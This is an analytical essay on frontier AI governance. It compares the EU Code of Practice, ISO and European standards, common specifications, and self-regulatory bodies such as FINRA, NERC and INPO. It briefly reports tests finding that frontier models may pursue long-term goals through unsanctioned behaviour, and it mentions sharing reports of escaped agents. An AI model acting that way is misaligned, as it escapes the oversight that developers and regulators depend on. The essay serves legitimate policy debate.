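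For the rarest and worst outcomes, even a complete record would be weak evidence of how well a rule works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year under a good rule and 5 per cent under a weak one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, under the good rule and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, under the weak one, so a regulator that had seen ten such years would still have little idea which rule it had.

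### Who could object to a bad draft?

Some people outside the developers can test frontier models, including METR's staff and government institutes in the United States and Britain. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems can neither detect the main risks nor judge the developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). But his own evidence includes tests by the British institute, which documented that frontier models may pursue long-term goals through unsanctioned behaviour. This counts against the broadest version of his claim, since public testers can evidently find such problems when they have access. In the United States they need the developers' permission, while the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access, though only since August 2026.

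The frontier AI industry has fewer opposing interests than the electronics industry had. The American state laws on frontier AI bind perhaps half a dozen companies, which share an interest in cheap tests and generous exemptions. They do disagree about regulation, but Meta's fight with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over federal oversight took place at the White House, not in a drafting group. A committee of only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no member with a commercial reason to challenge a self-serving clause.

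The European Commission has refused a text before, when companies wanted the international AI management standard to count under the AI Act. Its power over the Code of Practice for frontier models is less flexible, since it believes it must accept or reject the Code as a whole. The consumer organisation ANEC wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for judging standards and to replace its outside consultants with a permanent multidisciplinary team, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. No American authority has a comparable power to refuse a text, because the states do not approve a developer's safety framework before it applies.

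### Drafting times and model releases

In 2025 Anthropic released new versions of its largest model, Claude Opus, in May, August and November, about one every three months. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and two successors before the end of the year. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi) reports that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. The table assumes one major release every three months from a single developer.

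| Text | Drafting time | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | About 9 months | 3 |
| ISO standard | 18–36 months | 6–12 |
| EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard for AI | About 38 months | About 13 |
| Average European standard under the Commission's October 2026 proposal | 4 years | 16 |
| Average European standard now | 6 years | 24 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many releases are small steps. A rule that requires a company to test each new model or report incidents also stays useful when the next model appears, though a rule that names a particular test may not.

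Revising a regulation can be much quicker than writing one. WP.29 took about a decade to produce its driverless-vehicle regulation but can amend it at any of its three sessions a year. Amendments at that rate would almost keep pace with frontier model releases if the working groups could supply new text in time. However, each amendment then has to wait six months for objections.

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations and concluded that companies would also need more time, at least 12 months to apply the AI Act's standards instead of the roughly six they would have. Kilian runs a company that tests AI. Many of the organisations were small firms, so frontier developers could probably move faster, but even a year would cover four model releases.

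The Commission's October proposal would be a partial remedy. It would shorten drafting and let companies rely on interim documents while a committee finishes the full standard, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would also allow greater use of specifications written outside the European standards bodies, under certain safeguards. Using interim documents and outside specifications would save time, but these texts would have gone through less of the usual scrutiny.

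### What 50 standards experts told two Oxford researchers

Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, both at the University of Oxford, interviewed 50 experts to find out what international standards can do for advanced AI. They chose a mix of people who write standards in bodies such as ISO, work in rival organisations such as business consortia, or apply standards in companies or governments. They wanted outsiders because insiders have a stake in their own institutions, and one interviewee said that to some standards-makers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered ...".

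The interviews focused on standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models. Roberts and Ziosi warn that their case study does not represent all of AI governance, and they mostly report views without counting how many interviewees held them. Their findings are therefore better evidence of which problems exist than of how common those problems are.

Interviewees generally agreed that standards bodies could help, and credited them with a strong reputation and sound procedures. They were much more doubtful about questions of value. One cited the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most favoured group. An employer that interviews 50 per cent of male applicants, for instance, should interview at least 40 per cent of female applicants. The interviewee said it would be illegal to apply a standard built on that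 rule in Britain. One ISO/IEC report avoids the difficulty by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy and leaving fairness aside.

Frontier safety looks easier by comparison, since no country wants a model to help terrorists, but a committee would still have to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for a more useful model. Technical experts have no special authority over that decision either.

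Some interviewees were also concerned about who can take part. ISO and IEC's AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had joined. But another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to get comfortable with the procedures. A third contrasted well-paid experts who work for large technology companies and spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

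Those large companies are not always the ones that build frontier models. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent. Internet companies needed shared standards for their products to connect, but a chatbot works without any. An international committee could therefore be heavily influenced by industry and still lack the frontier developers' knowledge. OpenAI has since started planning a new body with Google and Anthropic, which fits what the interviewees said about it.

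Efforts to include more people had also slowed the work, because newcomers who could not attend regularly sometimes reopened points on which members had nearly agreed. The European Parliament's inquiry had accused carmakers' representatives of doing the same in the emissions working group. The interviewees described the newcomers as short of time and unfamiliar with the procedure, so reopening a topic is weak evidence of obstruction unless there is other evidence of a motive.

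Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations. A standards body could require a company to evaluate each model before release, keep records and assign responsibility for risks. A government AI institute or a business consortium would then specify the tests and update them as models change. Shipping containers don't need separate specifications like these because their standard already sets the required dimensions and performance.

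This division of labour suits the speed of AI better than asking ISO to do everything. But the specification would contain the details that matter most, such as the test and perhaps the pass mark. If a consortium of developers wrote it, they would make these choices outside the procedures that give the standards body its good reputation.

### Should developers hold the pen?

Developers have the strongest claim to write a rule when its meaning depends on how they build models. For example, some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces further improvements. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a pause would apply to a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or to one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Officials who did not know how the companies work could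 easily outlaw routine engineering, or write a rule that no company would have to obey. Lorica acknowledges being cautious about new regulation, but anyone drafting the rule would have to answer this question.

Critics can accept this and still want someone else to write the text. An official can question the engineers, publish a draft and ask what will not work, as the Code's independent chairs did. The companies then contribute what they know, but the official decides what to require. This works only if the official can recognise a self-serving objection, which requires much of the knowledge that Frazier thinks governments lack. Consultation also takes time, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI develops on a different timescale from federal rulemaking.

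The case against letting developers write the rules is that they have a financial interest in weak ones, and that weak rules could lead to serious harm. A strict testing rule might delay a model worth billions while a rival releases its own. The coalition that wrote to the Senate thinks AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that safety requires more than self-regulation. The EU was able to tighten its diesel rules after researchers measured the damage, although people breathed the fumes in the meantime. If a model helped someone spread a dangerous pathogen, revising the rule afterward would not help the victims.

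Defenders of industry drafting reply that developers have their own reason to prevent a disaster, because an accident at one company would turn the public and lawmakers against all of them. They add that the realistic alternative, in the United States at least, may be no common rules, since each developer now writes its own. Shared rules would make it easier to compare companies and notice which ones are cutting corners.

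The reply about self-interest is weaker when companies race. A company that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer industry. The reply about alternatives is better, because Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. But it justifies industry drafting only as a stopgap, and it does not justify giving the companies the final say over the text.

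Developers' knowledge is a stronger reason to let them write some clauses than others. They are well placed to say how to run a test, how long it takes and which results are unreliable, but they have no better claim than anyone else to set the pass mark when most of the people at risk are outside the company.

### A drafting track led by the European Commission

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, propose a "twin-track" system for drafting EU standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would stay in charge of texts that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over drafting where a product affects many groups in different settings, particularly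 if those groups' interests conflict with the provider's or the issue is politically contested.

Yeung and Shaw think the current standards for high-risk AI belong on the Commission's track because those standards affect fundamental rights. Frontier AI would fit the criteria for both tracks. A rule against helping people make weapons aims at minimum safety, which favors the standards bodies, but how strict to make it is intensely debated in politics, which favors the Commission. Someone would have to decide which criterion prevails, and a company would have good reason to lobby over that decision. Yeung and Shaw call for further work on the criteria.

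Texts on the Commission's track would be common specifications, detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself. Article 41 of the EU AI Act allows them for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but only if the Commission has already asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard. Those bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that deals inadequately with fundamental rights or does not follow the request. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable period.

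Before adopting a common specification, the Commission must consult an advisory forum and submit the text to a committee of member states. Companies that follow the specification gain a presumption of conformity, as they would with a harmonised standard, while those that depart from it must justify that their own solutions are at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard covering the same ground, it must repeal the relevant parts of the specification, so the standards bodies can still replace the Commission's text with their own.

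The standards for high-risk AI missed their deadlines, but the Commission told lawmakers that it was not considering common specifications, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission planned non-binding guidelines as a stopgap, at a time when several standards were not due until April 2027. That date may be an obstacle to adopting common specifications, because the Commission would have to argue that it lay beyond a "reasonable period".

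Article 41 is even harder to use for frontier models. Kilian and colleagues found in March 2025 that the Commission had not asked the standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models, and JTC 21's standards still do not cover them. The Commission could write its own text under this article only if it first requested such standards and the request failed.

Common specifications already work in medicine. In July 2022 the EU adopted a set for high-risk diagnostic tests, including blood tests for HIV and hepatitis. Manufacturers must follow them or show that their own solutions are at least as safe and perform as well, according to the European Commission. A laboratory can check such a test on samples whose infection status it already knows. Frontier AI has no equivalent check for most of its risks, and moving the drafting from companies to officials would not by itself supply one. The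 Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposes a benchmarking institute alongside common specifications. The new institute would address that gap more directly and take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately.

Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, wants common specifications used only in well-defined exceptional cases. Its paper *Common Specifications* counts ten EU laws that already provide for them and criticises proposals to add sixteen more. It objects that nobody has settled who will draft the specifications, whom the drafters will consult or whether they may reuse copyrighted ISO and IEC material. Drafting by government can therefore be less transparent than drafting by a standards committee. The board's advice reflects a trade agency's concern for international alignment, but the lack of settled drafting procedures would matter just as much to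 a consumer group.

### Independent chairs, paid experts and open papers

Some remedies would let a group keep drafting but change how it works. The independent chairs of the EU Code, who did not need consensus, finished it in about nine months. But a chair's independence depends on who appoints them, and because few people are qualified, some candidates will have worked for a developer or hope to work for one.

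Paying public-interest experts would help correct the imbalance of 80 hours to five. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, focused and continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries. Continuing grants matter because newcomers take time to become effective. If a newcomer needs 18 months, a two-year grant pays for only six months of fully effective work.

A dozen full-time experts would cost roughly €1 million a year, judging by the size of the EU's grant to the trade unions' confederation. People who can evaluate frontier models earn far more, but even several times that amount would be small compared with what the companies spend on developing a model.

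Disclosure is easier still. A group can publish each member's employer, each consultant's client and every written proposal, as the UN vehicle groups largely do for governments and associations. The Commission's October proposal would add transparency and accountability duties for the European standards bodies, though EUbusiness does not describe them in detail. Frontier AI companies have a fair reason to withhold some papers, since a submission on biological weapons tests might show someone how to pass the tests or build a weapon. A group can redact such passages and still publish who wrote the paper and which clause they wanted to change.

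If working groups published their papers, readers could trace where a clause came from, but only an outside evaluator with access to both the papers and the models could judge whether the clause is any good.

### Self-regulation under a statutory supervisor

American stockbrokers and nuclear operators have industry bodies that work alongside a federal regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. A board of independent technical experts would review models, the industry would fund the body and the federal government would supervise it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would also develop test protocols with government agencies and national laboratories.

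FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, is the usual model. According to the Cato Institute, FINRA and its predecessors wrote rules and relied on industry participants to inspect and discipline firms, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the final say on important decisions. The SEC can change a rule as well as reject it, so it has more control over the rules than the European Commission, which can reject part of a harmonised standard but cannot write a replacement. The Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading developers belong, lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, according to Lawfare.

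| Body | Who drafts | Who can refuse the text | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (stockbrokers) | Staff and industry members | The SEC, which can also amend it | Compulsory for almost all brokers dealing with the public |
| NERC (electricity grid) | Mostly industry experts | The federal energy regulator, which can send it back | Compliance is compulsory for grid operators |
| INPO (nuclear power) | Staff and experts from the plants | Nobody; the federal nuclear regulator writes separate binding rules | Voluntary, but all operators belong |
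| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | To be settled by its three founders | Nobody so far | Voluntary |

Fortune (2026) reported that the White House was considering SEC supervision for an AI body, and described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. But the federal energy regulator has similar authority over NERC, which writes reliability standards for the electricity grid. NERC's standards were voluntary until a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. Congress then made such standards enforceable under the energy regulator, which already understood the grid. The SEC knows a great deal about supervising private bodies but has no comparable background in AI, so Congress would probably do better to choose an agency that can judge tests of AI systems.

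The electric grid is the closest precedent for industry experts writing binding technical safety rules under supervision, but its failures were measurable and its many companies had different interests. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and public members outnumber industry members on its board. An AI body with half a dozen members could copy the public majority on the board, but not the spread of interests. Each company would also supply a large share of the budget, so offending one would put much of the body's funding at risk.

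FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which ran through an advisory business outside their authority. A frontier AI body would have a similar gap if it reviewed only models ready for release, because companies use their newest models internally first. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked for evaluations before internal use as well as before release. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies in AI, but not as a substitute for public oversight.

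The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, warns that the arrangement might also face a constitutional challenge. American courts generally let private bodies help regulate only if a federal agency stays in control. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. By the same reasoning, an AI body might need an agency's approval before blocking a model's release, and the agency would need enough expertise to decide quickly.

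Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade plants, company chiefs learn how their rivals scored, and an industry insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO keeps the reports confidential, which encourages plants to be frank but prevents the public from checking its work. The federal nuclear regulator still writes the binding rules and does its own inspections. INPO is therefore evidence that industry can help with safety above a legal minimum, but it is little evidence for letting industry write that minimum.

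Its peer pressure worked partly because another meltdown anywhere could have closed plants everywhere. Most utilities also sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing safety lessons. Frontier developers may also fear a common backlash, but they compete for the same customers and staff. They could exchange reports of escaped agents more readily than details of how they train a model, so incident reporting would be a natural first task for such a body.
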